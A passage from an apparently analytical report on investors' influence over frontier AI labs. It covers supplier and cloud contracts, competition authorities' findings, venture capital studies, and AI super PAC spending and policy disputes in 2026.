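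AMD had promised Anthropic up to $5 billion, which it would pay as Anthropic received and started using its chips. Such a condition could influence which chips a lab chooses, because switching to Nvidia would mean giving up some of the money. It gives AMD no obvious way to influence how Anthropic tests or releases a model. AMD gave up some of its leverage by paying $2.5 billion at the listing, since Anthropic got half the money without having to meet the milestones first. Together, Google and AMD paid $12.5 billion that had previously been conditional.

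Owning a small stake in a customer gives a supplier little reason to charge it less. Broadcom bought less than 0.1% of Anthropic. If it charged Anthropic an extra $100 million, it would collect the full amount as a supplier and lose less than $100,000 as a shareholder. Google, which owns 13.4%, would lose $13.4 million on the same price rise and still gain $86.6 million overall. But Broadcom is also a lender to Anthropic, so it has a reason not to charge so much that Anthropic can't repay it.

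Anthropic's contracts commit it to spending about $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of that is due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. The $117 billion that Anthropic expects to keep from its share sales more than covers that year but is only 13% of the total, so future customers and investors will have to supply the rest.

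These bills could put pressure on a decision about safety even if nobody made a threat. If Anthropic held back a new model for six months, roughly $35 billion in payments would fall due during that time. Its existing models would still bring in money, so a delay need not be ruinous, but a lab with smaller commitments could afford to wait longer.

Suppliers depend on Anthropic too. A chip company that has expanded its factories for such an order would be badly hurt if Anthropic cancelled it. Anthropic also buys from several competing companies. In May, Anthropic (2026) announced agreements with Amazon for up to five gigawatts of computing capacity and with Google and Broadcom for another five, and it rents chips from SpaceX, the owner of xAI. Three of these suppliers build their own AI models, but they would have to act together to cut Anthropic off completely. Zinner found contractual rights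 over payments, milestones and unpaid rent, but no evidence that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

### What competition authorities found

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to answer questions and hand over internal documents. Its staff reported a year later that at least one cloud company had a right to advance notice of its partner lab's important decisions. In at least one partnership, leaders of the cloud company could advise the lab.

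One contract required the lab to keep the models on its partner's cloud as up to date as those it sold directly, so the lab could not launch a new model on its own service first. Of the known terms, this comes closest to giving an investor a right over a release, but it concerns where and when customers can get the model. The cloud company could not use it to force a release or to stop one it thought dangerous.

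The staff also found that the labs had to spend much of the investment on their investors' clouds. Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, according to public reports, and Anthropic had promised to spend at least $3 billion with Google. Amazon had invested $8 billion, and Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon, not counting anything it agreed to spend after Amazon's last investment. These commitments make it harder for a lab to switch clouds, as does the technical work of moving. OpenAI agreed to move its work to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019 and still seemed to be moving it 17 months later.

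Cloud companies learned a lot about the labs from these deals. One looked at its partner's revenue every week. Another had access to the text its partner's models produced and planned to use it to train its own models. Nadella said in court that Microsoft could place 20 of its employees full-time at OpenAI. For a company that also builds AI models, this knowledge may be more useful than a board seat, which would come with a legal duty to the lab.

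The FTC's staff had no evidence from other start-ups, smaller cloud companies or customers, and said they could not judge the effect on competition without it. They didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. They noted that companies had used their consultation rights to different degrees, but confidentiality rules forced the staff to black out many of the examples, so readers can't check which investor changed which decision. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, said the report showed how partnerships "can create lock-in", while her staff wrote more cautiously that the partnerships could make it harder for labs to switch.

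The report came out three days before a change of president. Two of the five commissioners objected to part of it, and one of them, Andrew Ferguson, then became chairman (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). In August, the law firm Troutman still considered the report's significance uncertain (*Cloud and Competition Policy*, 2025).

European authorities asked the narrower question of whether the investments amounted to takeovers. The European Commission concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can also examine "material influence", or enough power to affect a company's policy without controlling it. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had probably had such influence over OpenAI since 2019, but it could not review the partnership as a merger because it did not find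 that the influence had since grown into control. The events of November 2023 fit the description of material influence, since Microsoft could shape the outcome but had been unable to prevent Sam Altman's dismissal.

The British authority decided in November 2024 that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google had invested about $2.5 billion by then. On one day in November 2026, it spent four times that amount on Anthropic shares.

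## What statistical studies show about venture investors' effects on companies

While Britain's competition authority judged influence one partnership at a time, economists have compared thousands of start-ups to see whether venture investors change companies or merely pick those that would have done well anyway. Nearly all of this research covers companies far smaller than a frontier lab.

### Why good results don't prove influence

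Earlier studies compared venture-funded companies with similar-looking companies that weren't funded. Tuck School of Business' *Flying High* explains that these studies couldn't separate an investor's help from an investor's judgement. Suppose four of the ten start-ups a venture firm backs succeed, but only one of ten similar-looking start-ups without its money does. The firm's advice may explain the difference, or its partners may have noticed something when they met the founders that no database records.

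No fund would assign venture money at random, so researchers need another way to separate investors' effects on companies from their choice of which companies to fund. In *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend used new airline routes, because a partner who can fly direct is likely to visit more often. A new route could therefore change how much attention investors gave to companies they had already chosen.

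One of their examples is Anesta, a drug company in Salt Lake City with an investor near Boston. Until 1988 the quickest journey between them meant a stop in Chicago. Then Delta introduced a direct flight. The researchers' estimate for such a case is

effect = (Anesta after − Anesta before) − (others after − others before),

where "others" are companies whose investors had no new route. The subtraction removes anything that raised patenting everywhere. The full data cover 22,986 American companies between 1977 and 2006, with 1,131 pairs of company and lead investor that gained a faster route. The average saving was 126 minutes per round trip.

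After a new route opened, companies produced 3.1% more patents, and each patent received 5.8% more citations. Their chance of going public in a given year rose by about 1.0 percentage point, and their chance of either going public or selling for more than $25 million rose by 1.4 points.

Airlines add flights to booming cities, where companies might file more patents anyway, so the researchers also controlled for yearly changes at other companies in the same city. The results held for routes that came from airline mergers or new hubs, which no start-up could have caused. Patenting didn't improve before the flights began, and most of the gain took one to two years to appear.

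Bernstein and his co-authors couldn't observe the visits, so they surveyed 306 venture capitalists, and 86% agreed that direct flights increase the time investors spend at companies. The study is good evidence that investors affect companies after choosing them. It measures only the effect of somewhat easier visits, so an engaged investor's total effect could be much larger. But it can't show whether investors pushed founders into anything, because help with hiring could produce the same numbers.

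The gains came from lead investors. A new route that brought one of the other investors closer had no measurable effect. At least for innovation, the gains were also larger at younger companies. The effect on patents was about 4.5 times as large at the seed and early stages as at later stages, and the effect on citations was 3.4 times as large.

### Who controls a start-up's board

A majority on the board gives investors more influence over a company than visits do. Ewens and Malenko (2025), in *Board Dynamics over the Startup Life Cycle*, tracked directors as they joined and left the boards of venture-backed companies. In an earlier version, they reported that a new board typically has four members and that the founders control it. After the second round of funding, the median board has an independent director who can break a tie between founders and investors. Such directors are particularly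 common where founders and investors have more to disagree about. Venture investors gain control of the board at later stages.

Venture investors would usually have controlled Anthropic's board well before it listed, but they elected only one director, and they elect none at OpenAI. An effect that economists find in ordinary late-stage start-ups may depend on a board majority, which no venture firm has at either lab.

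### Two readings of common ownership

Common ownership, in which one investor holds shares in several competitors, may help the companies by spreading useful knowledge among them and keeping them from duplicating work. It may also harm them if the investor discourages them from competing or passes one company's plans to another. Alarm.com, for example, sued its investor ABS Capital for misusing confidential information after ABS backed a direct competitor.

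An investor who persuades the weaker of two companies to drop a product saves money and also removes a competitor, so the same decision can fit both readings. *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency* (Taylor, Li and Liu, 2023) found this pattern among drug developers. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the sample covers 1,045 drug projects in the first phase of human trials, run by 481 American start-ups with money from 764 venture firms between 2015 and 2018. Of the start-ups, 39% shared an investor with a close competitor.

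The researchers looked at what a start-up did after a competitor made progress on a closely related drug. If the two shared a venture investor, the lagging start-up was less likely to advance its own project and less likely to get more venture money. Other investors often didn't replace the lost funding.

The venture firm NEA backed two Boston companies, Intarcia and Rhythm, that were testing obesity drugs. By December 2012, Rhythm's drug had reached the second phase of trials. NEA stopped funding Intarcia, which gave up its obesity drug and turned to diabetes. Knowledge at Wharton calls this a "horse race" strategy, in which an investor backs close competitors, waits for one to get ahead and then stops funding the other.

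Taylor and his co-authors found evidence for both motives. The effects were stronger where research cost more, which is consistent with investors wanting to avoid duplication. They were also stronger where the technologies were similar and there was already little competition, which is consistent with investors wanting market power for the surviving drug. Drug categories with more common ownership produced more approved drugs per dollar of venture funding, but this is only a correlation.

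In an earlier abstract of their paper, Li, Liu and Taylor wrote that common ownership stifles competition, though only in limited circumstances: few competitors, larger stakes, similar technologies and early-stage projects. In the published abstract, they put more emphasis on efficiency and say that common ownership has both social benefits and social costs. They don't say in either abstract which are larger.

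### A change in the law and a more cheerful result

Eldar and Grennan (2023), in *Common Venture Capital Investors and Startup Growth*, found that start-ups benefit from sharing investors with other start-ups in their industry. They studied almost 15,000 start-ups in many industries from 1995 to 2018, a period when eight states let companies waive their right to sue an investor or director who took a business opportunity elsewhere. The waivers made it safer for a venture partner to work with several start-ups in one industry.

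After a state changed its law, start-ups incorporated there became 11.8 percentage points more likely to share an investor with another start-up in their industry. Eldar and Grennan used these legal changes to estimate how sharing an investor affects a start-up. If the laws affected start-ups only by making shared investors more common, any later improvement must have come from those investors.

On that assumption, having a shared investor led to 1.14 more funding rounds, in a sample where the median start-up raised two. The chance of going public rose by 3.7 percentage points and the chance of failure fell by 12.5 points. The chance of being sold rose by 2.1 points, though the evidence for this is weaker.

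The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the laws helped start-ups only through shared investors. If 11.8% of start-ups gained a shared investor and each of them became 12.5 points less likely to fail, the overall failure rate would drop by only about 1.5 points. The method in effect divides this smaller drop by 0.118 to get the larger one. If the laws also helped start-ups in another way, the calculation would multiply that benefit by more than eight and count it as an effect of shared investors. Eldar and Grennan ran many checks, including one on start-ups whose ownership the laws were unlikely to affect, which showed no sign of a separate benefit. They accept that they can't rule one out, and common investment may already have been rising before the laws changed.

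Shared investors seem to help start-ups through venture directors. Start-ups with a shared investor had 1.8 more venture directors on average. Among start-ups with no venture director, Eldar and Grennan found no link between having a shared investor and going public or failing. The link was strongest where the director also sat on another start-up's board.

### Which company the investor backed first

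A shared investor can help one company at another's expense, which may explain why the two studies disagree. Leccese (2025), in *Strategic Investment in Competitors*, sorted technology start-ups into about 200 narrow fields and compared start-ups that shared an investor with a competitor to those that didn't. When an investor backed two competitors, the second one backed raised at least 48% more venture money than start-ups with no shared investor. The first did worse than start-ups with no shared investor, unless both investments came in the same year.

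Part of the advantage is selection, since an investor who already knows a field may choose better the second time. Leccese argues that the investor then also gives more support to the better company. A simplified version of his model shows when an investor would prefer to shut one down. Two start-ups succeed with probabilities q₁ and q₂. A success is worth R to the investor if the other start-up fails, but only R(1 − φ) if both succeed, where φ lies between ½ and 1 and measures how strongly they compete. Keeping both is worth

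R(q₁ + q₂ − 2φq₁q₂),

while closing the first leaves Rq₂. Closing it pays if q₂ is greater than 1/(2φ). With R at $10 billion, probabilities of 40% and 70%, and φ at 0.8, the investor expects $6.5 billion from keeping both and $7 billion from closing the weaker one.

The model assumes that two successes together are worth no more than one. This assumption may fit two drugs for the same disease better than AI labs, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both become far more valuable while competing for the same customers. The model also assumes that the investor can close a company at no cost, which Leccese admits is often untrue of minority shareholders.

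Still, the result makes OpenAI's request that its investors avoid rivals look sensible. Sequoia backed OpenAI before Anthropic, so if Leccese's pattern holds here, OpenAI has reason for concern rather than Anthropic.

### Venture firms with stakes in several labs

At least 95 investors have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to PitchBook data in *Silicon Valley's big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. That is about 41% of OpenAI's roughly 230 investors and 32% of Anthropic's roughly 300. NDTV reports nearly the same proportions from an earlier Wired analysis. Some of the 95 bought their shares from employees or other shareholders, so they may never have negotiated with the labs.

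The table lists venture and growth investors reported to have invested in more than one lab. It draws partly on Bloomberg Law's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) and Powered by AI's *With AI, investor loyalty is (almost) dead* (2026), a repost of a TechCrunch report.

| Firm | Labs backed | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Sequoia Capital | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI | Backed OpenAI in 2021 and xAI in 2024; helped lead Anthropic's May 2026 round |
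| Founders Fund | OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX | Early SpaceX investor; joined Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026 |
| Altimeter | OpenAI, Anthropic | Joined OpenAI's 2024 round; helped lead Anthropic's May 2026 round |
| Iconiq and Insight Partners | OpenAI, Anthropic | Joined Anthropic's February 2026 round as existing OpenAI investors |
| Coatue | OpenAI, Anthropic | Listed by PitchBook as an investor in both |
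| Sound Ventures | OpenAI, Anthropic | Backed OpenAI first, then Anthropic, with both chief executives' permission |

Some firms have backed only one of the rival AI companies. *Norms fading, investors make bets on AI rivalry* (Torrence and Mascarenhas, 2026) names Thrive as a firm supporting OpenAI over Anthropic.

None of the firms in the table has a partner on the board of OpenAI or Anthropic. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a 1914 US antitrust law, generally forbids one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations. The antitrust agencies have argued that it also covers an investment firm that puts two people on competitors' boards. Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital, who joined Anthropic's board after Spark led a round in 2023, therefore couldn't have joined OpenAI's too. The law doesn't stop a firm from owning shares in both labs.

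It also allows a firm to have a director at one lab and shares in the other. Adebayo Ogunlesi, a senior BlackRock executive, sits on OpenAI's board, and Deep News' *Capital Shows No Allegiance* calls BlackRock's investment in Anthropic the most striking conflict of interest among the shared investors. But the law restricts direct competitors from sharing a director, the arrangement that seems to help start-ups in Eldar and Grennan's data.

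Recent research on AI companies maps their connections but does not measure investors' effects on them. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents. Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had the most relationships involving capital in the first half of 2026, and Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia and Lightspeed were also among the hubs.

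The researchers grouped organisations that had many connections in common. The most prominent members of OpenAI's group included Microsoft, AMD, Oracle and SoftBank, and those of Anthropic's included Amazon and US federal agencies. Andreessen Horowitz and Lightspeed were grouped with the French lab Mistral. Chip and computing relationships were more concentrated than investment relationships. Their concentration was about what it would be among 18 equally active companies, compared with 83 for investment. That fits the idea that a lab can replace an investor more easily than a chip supplier. But the study counts relationships regardless of size, and its search started from 36 model developers, so it can't show who has power over whom.

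### Racing and cooperation on safety

Suppose two labs each plan to spend $10 billion training very similar models. An investor who owned much of both might want one to stop, to save the $10 billion or to charge customers more. Either way, the race between them would slow. Shared knowledge could speed it up, because a lab that learned its competitor's methods could catch up sooner. An investor using the horse-race strategy also adds competitors at the start by funding several companies and dropping the weaker ones only later.

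Common ownership could help with safety work that benefits more than one lab. Anton, Ederer and colleagues (2024) show in a theoretical model that companies do too little research when others benefit from it, and that common owners reduce this problem because they also own shares in those other companies. Suppose a safety measure costs one lab $1 billion and prevents an accident that would cost it and its competitor $600 million each. The lab loses $400 million by paying for the measure, but the two labs together gain $200 million, so an owner of both should favour it.

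A fund with 0.1% of each lab would gain $200,000, which is hardly worth a partner's time. Even an investor who owned both labs outright would have no financial reason to prevent harm that falls entirely on the public.

Antitrust law also limits what labs can agree to. In one version of *Coordinated pausing*, a proposal by Alaga and Schuett, labs hire the same outside auditor and promise to pause some research if a model fails its tests. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) explains that a pause required by law would not violate antitrust law, but OpenAI's voluntary promise to stop competing with a safety-minded project close to building advanced AI could raise problems. An investor who carried messages between labs about slowing down might make an agreement easier to reach, but could also make the agreement look like a cartel.

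So far, shared investors have not visibly restrained the labs' spending on computing, which has grown along with the number of these investors. That doesn't prove the investors had no effect, because the labs might have spent even more without them.

### From small start-ups to frontier labs

Like the drug developers, frontier labs are few in number, have similar technologies and do very expensive research. Li and his co-authors found stronger effects under all three conditions. But they also found stronger effects where the investor had a larger stake and the project was at an early stage, and neither condition holds for a venture firm that bought a fraction of 1% of Anthropic in 2026. By contrast, when Facebook went public, Accel owned 11.4% and three venture investors sat on the board.

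A venture firm's threat to withhold money is also much weaker against Anthropic, which could replace the firm far more easily than Intarcia could. The airline study also gives little reason to expect small shareholders to have an effect, since it found none when the investor wasn't the lead. Sequoia and Altimeter helped lead Anthropic's May round, but Bernstein and his co-authors define the lead as the investor who has been with a company longest, and both firms were new investors.

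Venture firms had a better chance of shaping Anthropic in its first years, but Anjney Midha, one of its investors, says more than 20 turned it down. The studies apply more directly to the small AI and robotics companies that venture firms are funding now, where a partner may lead the round, join the board and own a tenth of the shares.

Among the labs' current shareholders, the large technology companies come closest to having the power NEA had over Intarcia. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and if one lab fell behind, they could give scarce chips or computing power to the other. No study has tested whether this happens. The methods above need hundreds of companies, and there are only a handful of frontier labs.

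## What political records show about venture investors and AI policy

Venture investors with no vote at a frontier lab can still try to change the laws it has to follow, either directly or through trade associations such as the NVCA. Their election spending is the easiest of these efforts to trace. An American super PAC can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates, but it has to name its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Some nonprofits can spend on elections without naming donors, as long as election spending isn't their main activity. Lobbyists have to report what clients pay them and which subjects they raise, but not what outcome they asked for.

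### Fairshake and Leading the Future

Crypto companies and investors launched Fairshake, a network of super PACs, in late 2023. It has separate arms for supporting Republicans and Democrats, and its ads rarely mention crypto. In 2024 Fairshake spent about $40 million against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio who was sceptical of the industry, and claimed credit when he lost.

Leading the Future copied this design for AI in August 2025 and shares a strategist with Fairshake, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker of technology companies' campaign money. The group wants one light federal law on AI that would override state laws. Moore (2025) reported in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* that it had already amassed $100 million. But the group's report to the Federal Election Commission (2026) listed only $50.3 million received by the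 end of 2025.

The gap persisted in 2026. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Leading the Future and its affiliates claimed more than $140 million in April, while Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows $75.5 million in the super PAC's filings through March. The rest may be pledges, or money for an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't name its donors.

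The table also includes Public First, a rival network that wants stricter AI rules. The table draws on the page on Leading the Future and on Citation Needed's *FairShake* and *Public First*. The figures for Public First run only to late October.

| | Fairshake | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised for 2026 | $147.1 million | $80.8 million | $12.9 million |
| Main donors | Coinbase, $64.3 million; Ripple, $48.5 million; a16z's founders, $24 million | a16z's founders, $50 million; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Its parent nonprofit; Anthropic employees, $3.2 million |
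| Spent on races | $154.5 million | $37.6 million | $23.3 million |
| Largest race | Ohio Senate, $56.6 million | New York's 12th District, $8.2 million | New York's 12th District, $13.2 million |

Fairshake could spend more than it raised because it had $64 million left over from 2024, as White reports.

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded a16z, supplied about 16% of the new money for Fairshake, a crypto super PAC, but 62% of the new money for Leading the Future, an AI super PAC. They had given Fairshake at least $44 million in the 2024 election cycle, according to Citation Needed's *Follow the Crypto 2024*. So their political giving had shifted towards AI more than a year before the firm dropped "crypto" from its fund's name. The filings list the AI gifts under the two men's own names, which means they were not spending limited partners' money.

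They gave the two networks $74 million, making them the largest donors to the biggest AI network and the third largest to the crypto network. That sum is tiny compared with a frontier lab's funding round.

Both networks seek allies in both parties, so their ads can make opposite appeals. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. An ad for Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, praised him because he "fought back against MAGA", while one for Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, called him a "MAGA warrior". A donor who mainly wants votes for a federal AI law can consistently support both men, but voters who saw only one of the ads would not have learned this.

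### Anthropic's restricted gift

Public First's donors are harder to identify. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, and five other Anthropic employees gave a total of about $2.2 million. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's parent nonprofit, Public First Action. Newspapers widely assumed that this money would pay for election ads, and neither side corrected them.

Transformer, a publication about AI politics, asked Anthropic whether the gift broke a ban on political contributions by government contractors. Anthropic replied that it had forbidden the group to spend the money on federal elections, according to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*. When it gave another $20 million in July, Anthropic (2026) said that neither gift could be used to influence any candidate's election, at any level of government.

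The restriction on Anthropic's gift matters less than it seems to, because the gift still raises the amount Public First Action can spend on elections. The group said in June that it had raised $80 million, and Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that only $20 million of this had come from Anthropic by then. Lawyers usually read the tax rules as requiring a nonprofit to keep election spending below half of its total spending. With the $60 million from other donors alone, the group could spend almost $30 million on elections. Anthropic's $20 million raises that limit to almost $40 million, even if all of it goes to public education. Transformer points out that the gift also made Public First look like a serious opponent.

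Most of the other donors are unknown. The nonprofit passed nearly $10 million to Public First's Democratic arm in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticises this secrecy, and the criticism applies equally to Leading the Future's nonprofit.

Groups that want stricter rules also outspent the industry's network on congressional races. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide that uses Transformer's data, lists $44.4 million for safety and populist groups and $27.9 million for the industry side. Citation Needed puts Leading the Future's spending almost $10 million higher, but that would still be less than the safety and populist groups spent.

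Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in political donations from AI companies, executives and investors, and argues that this money is drowning out ordinary voters. Its objection to secret and unlimited money is sound. But the total combines donations from Anthropic and Andreessen, who fund opposing sides.

### What the money bought in November

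Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026. Fairshake boasted afterwards that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), which uses a slightly different count, reports that Fairshake backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite and in 10 of 18 competitive ones. Any donor could reach a success rate above 90% by backing enough certain winners. About half of Fairshake's spending went to losing campaigns.

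The most expensive loss was in Ohio, where crypto groups spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. Crypto spending against him was also heavy in 2024, when he lost. Because 2024 was a good year for Republicans and the year he won was a terrible one for them, the national mood probably mattered more than the ads in both races.

The AI networks mostly avoided close contests in the autumn. A week before the election, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The exception was South Carolina, where Leading the Future spent about $5 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won.

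The two networks had fought each other directly in June, over the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law on frontier AI. Public First spent considerably more to help him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so even if the ads decided the race, the nomination still went to a supporter of AI regulation. The ads may have frightened legislators elsewhere, an effect election results can't measure.

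The day after the midterms, Transformer's editor wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that industry groups had fallen flat while safety groups had "won big" (Hashim, 2026). He expects members of Congress to be less afraid of industry money as a result. His verdict on the industry groups is well supported, but it is more doubtful that the safety groups' money won races. More than half of Public First's spending went to Bores, and most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. All 11 candidates opposed by two populist groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, also lost, but a wave election can defeat candidates without a super PAC's help.

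Hashim doesn't think AI decided many votes, except in local races and ballot measures. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Both can be right, because voters may care about AI and still choose the party they would have chosen anyway. The ballot measures are clearer evidence of public opinion, since voters voted against data centres in 40 of 41.

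### Investors in government

Several venture investors have taken government posts since 2025. Sriram Krishnan left a16z to advise the White House on AI, and Scott Kupor, a managing partner at the firm, became head of the federal personnel office. Berger (2026) reports in *Andreessen, Anton, Masters Headline Conservative Defense Policy Board* that Andreessen joined the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon, in June 2026. His firm has invested in companies that sell weapons, though the board doesn't make weapons purchases.

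These connections don't always work. Trump nominated Brian Quintenz, the head of policy at a16z's crypto arm, to lead the agency that regulates derivatives, then withdrew the nomination in autumn 2025 after other crypto investors objected.

David Sacks has had the most direct role in AI policy. He founded the venture firm Craft Ventures, became Trump's adviser on AI and crypto in 2025, and now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He also co-hosts *All-In*, a podcast by four technology investors. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) describes the wider alliance between Trump's movement and Silicon Valley as an unlikely but durable marriage of convenience.

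Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) accuses Sacks of steering policy to benefit an industry in which he has large investments. The New York Times made a similar case in November 2025, counting 708 technology investments that he still held, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. The White House had given Sacks ethics waivers, which allow an official to work on matters that could affect his own holdings. He and Craft had sold more than $200 million of crypto assets before he received them.

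Sacks called the article a "nothing burger". His spokeswoman said that he had followed the ethics rules and that the story of a conflict of interest was false. The waivers support his claim to have acted legally, but they don't remove the conflict, because an official needs a waiver only if he has a financial interest. But both he and the president he worked for argued publicly for light regulation for years, so the holdings don't prove that he would have given different advice without them.

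Innovation Council Action campaigns against AI regulation. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, found a Utah company filing that lists Craft's president and its chief operating officer as two of the group's three directors. Craft replied that it was not a donor and was not involved, and that employees may join nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. The group had promised to spend $100 million on the midterms, but its super PAC closed without raising or spending anything. In late October the group's director of government affairs registered as a lobbyist.

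### The fight over state AI laws

Investors and AI companies have tried for two years to stop states from writing their own AI rules. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have blocked most state AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. The vote fits poorly with Campaign Legal Center's claim that corporations tend to get the policies they pay for, though Leading the Future did not exist at the time. The Brennan Center (2025) reported that the ban's supporters were already planning another attempt.

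In December 2025 Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asking Sacks to help draft a federal law to override them. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* argues that the order defies voters in both Republican and Democratic states. An order can't cancel a state law by itself. That takes a court ruling or an act of Congress, which is why the midterms mattered so much to the AI networks. Stan (2026) writes in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the industry groups' main aims are to block state rules and punish lawmakers who push them.

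The investors argue that regulation entrenches big companies, and that fifty sets of rules are worse than one. This argument has some merit. If compliance cost $50 million a year, that would be about 0.1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in May, but a quarter of the $200 million that the start-up Mirendil raised in its seed round. Investors also argue that slowing American companies helps China.

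Critics answer that a16z and other firms are protecting their portfolios, which include large labs as well as small companies. Leading the Future's decision to target Bores supports this view, because the RAISE Act regulates large developers of frontier models, not ordinary start-ups. The group's supporters could reply that one state's law encourages others to go further, and that start-ups will eventually bear costs imposed on the labs whose models they use. That may be true, but it is a much less direct argument for protecting small companies than if the law regulated them.

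A single federal standard could also be strict. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have proposed the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI that would override some state rules. Hashim expects the next Congress to pass a tougher law, with compulsory testing, government approval for the most powerful models and more freedom for states. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argues that Democrats shouldn't wait for the 2028 election. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks that a federal standard is possible but that differences between states will remain. Any such law would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto.

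If Hashim is right, the investors could get the national law they asked for and like it less than the state laws. Anthropic would probably be more comfortable with it, since it has supported transparency laws in several states and wants the federal government to be able to slow or block models that could cause a catastrophe.

### Amodei's proposal and "regulatory capture"

In September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) found that Trump and Congress were in no hurry to act. According to Hallas's *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026), Sacks suggested that the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, which had helped start the debate, was "orchestrated".

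Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, summarises Sacks's more substantial reply as telling the labs to go ahead and slow down without asking for anything in return. Sacks prefers product liability, under which companies pay for harm their products cause, to government approval of models in advance.

Liability lets companies experiment and doesn't require officials to predict which model is dangerous. But a company can't pay out more than it is worth, so lawsuits are the weakest deterrent to the largest disasters. A lab that slows down alone also loses customers to those that don't, and an agreement among the labs could break antitrust law. Labs therefore have a reason to want the government involved even if they don't want to keep out competitors.

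In November Amodei set out a fuller plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. A lab would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the regulated companies instead of the public.

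Some of the plan would help Anthropic against newcomers, because it already has staff who test models and deal with regulators, while a new lab would have to hire them. But the waiting period would apply to whoever has just built a much stronger model, and competitors could use those two or three months to catch up. A company that wanted only to protect its lead would be unlikely to propose this, so the charge of regulatory capture is weak for the delay. The charge is plausible for the fixed costs of staffing, though a law could reduce those costs for smaller labs.

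Sacks's investments would probably benefit from lighter rules, and Amodei's company might benefit from some of the heavier ones. These interests are a reason to check both men's arguments carefully, but they don't show which policy is better.

The dispute also divides investors from the labs they finance. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI and Musk's xAI. The heads of both companies supported the September call while the firm's founders were funding a campaign against strict rules. A lab may gain from a law that slows all its competitors, but a venture firm with hundreds of start-ups is more likely to want models to improve quickly and cheaply, whoever makes them.

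OpenAI's leaders are divided too. Brockman, its president, was one of the main donors to the Leading the Future network, but in October Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. The network finished the campaign with just over $20 million unspent.
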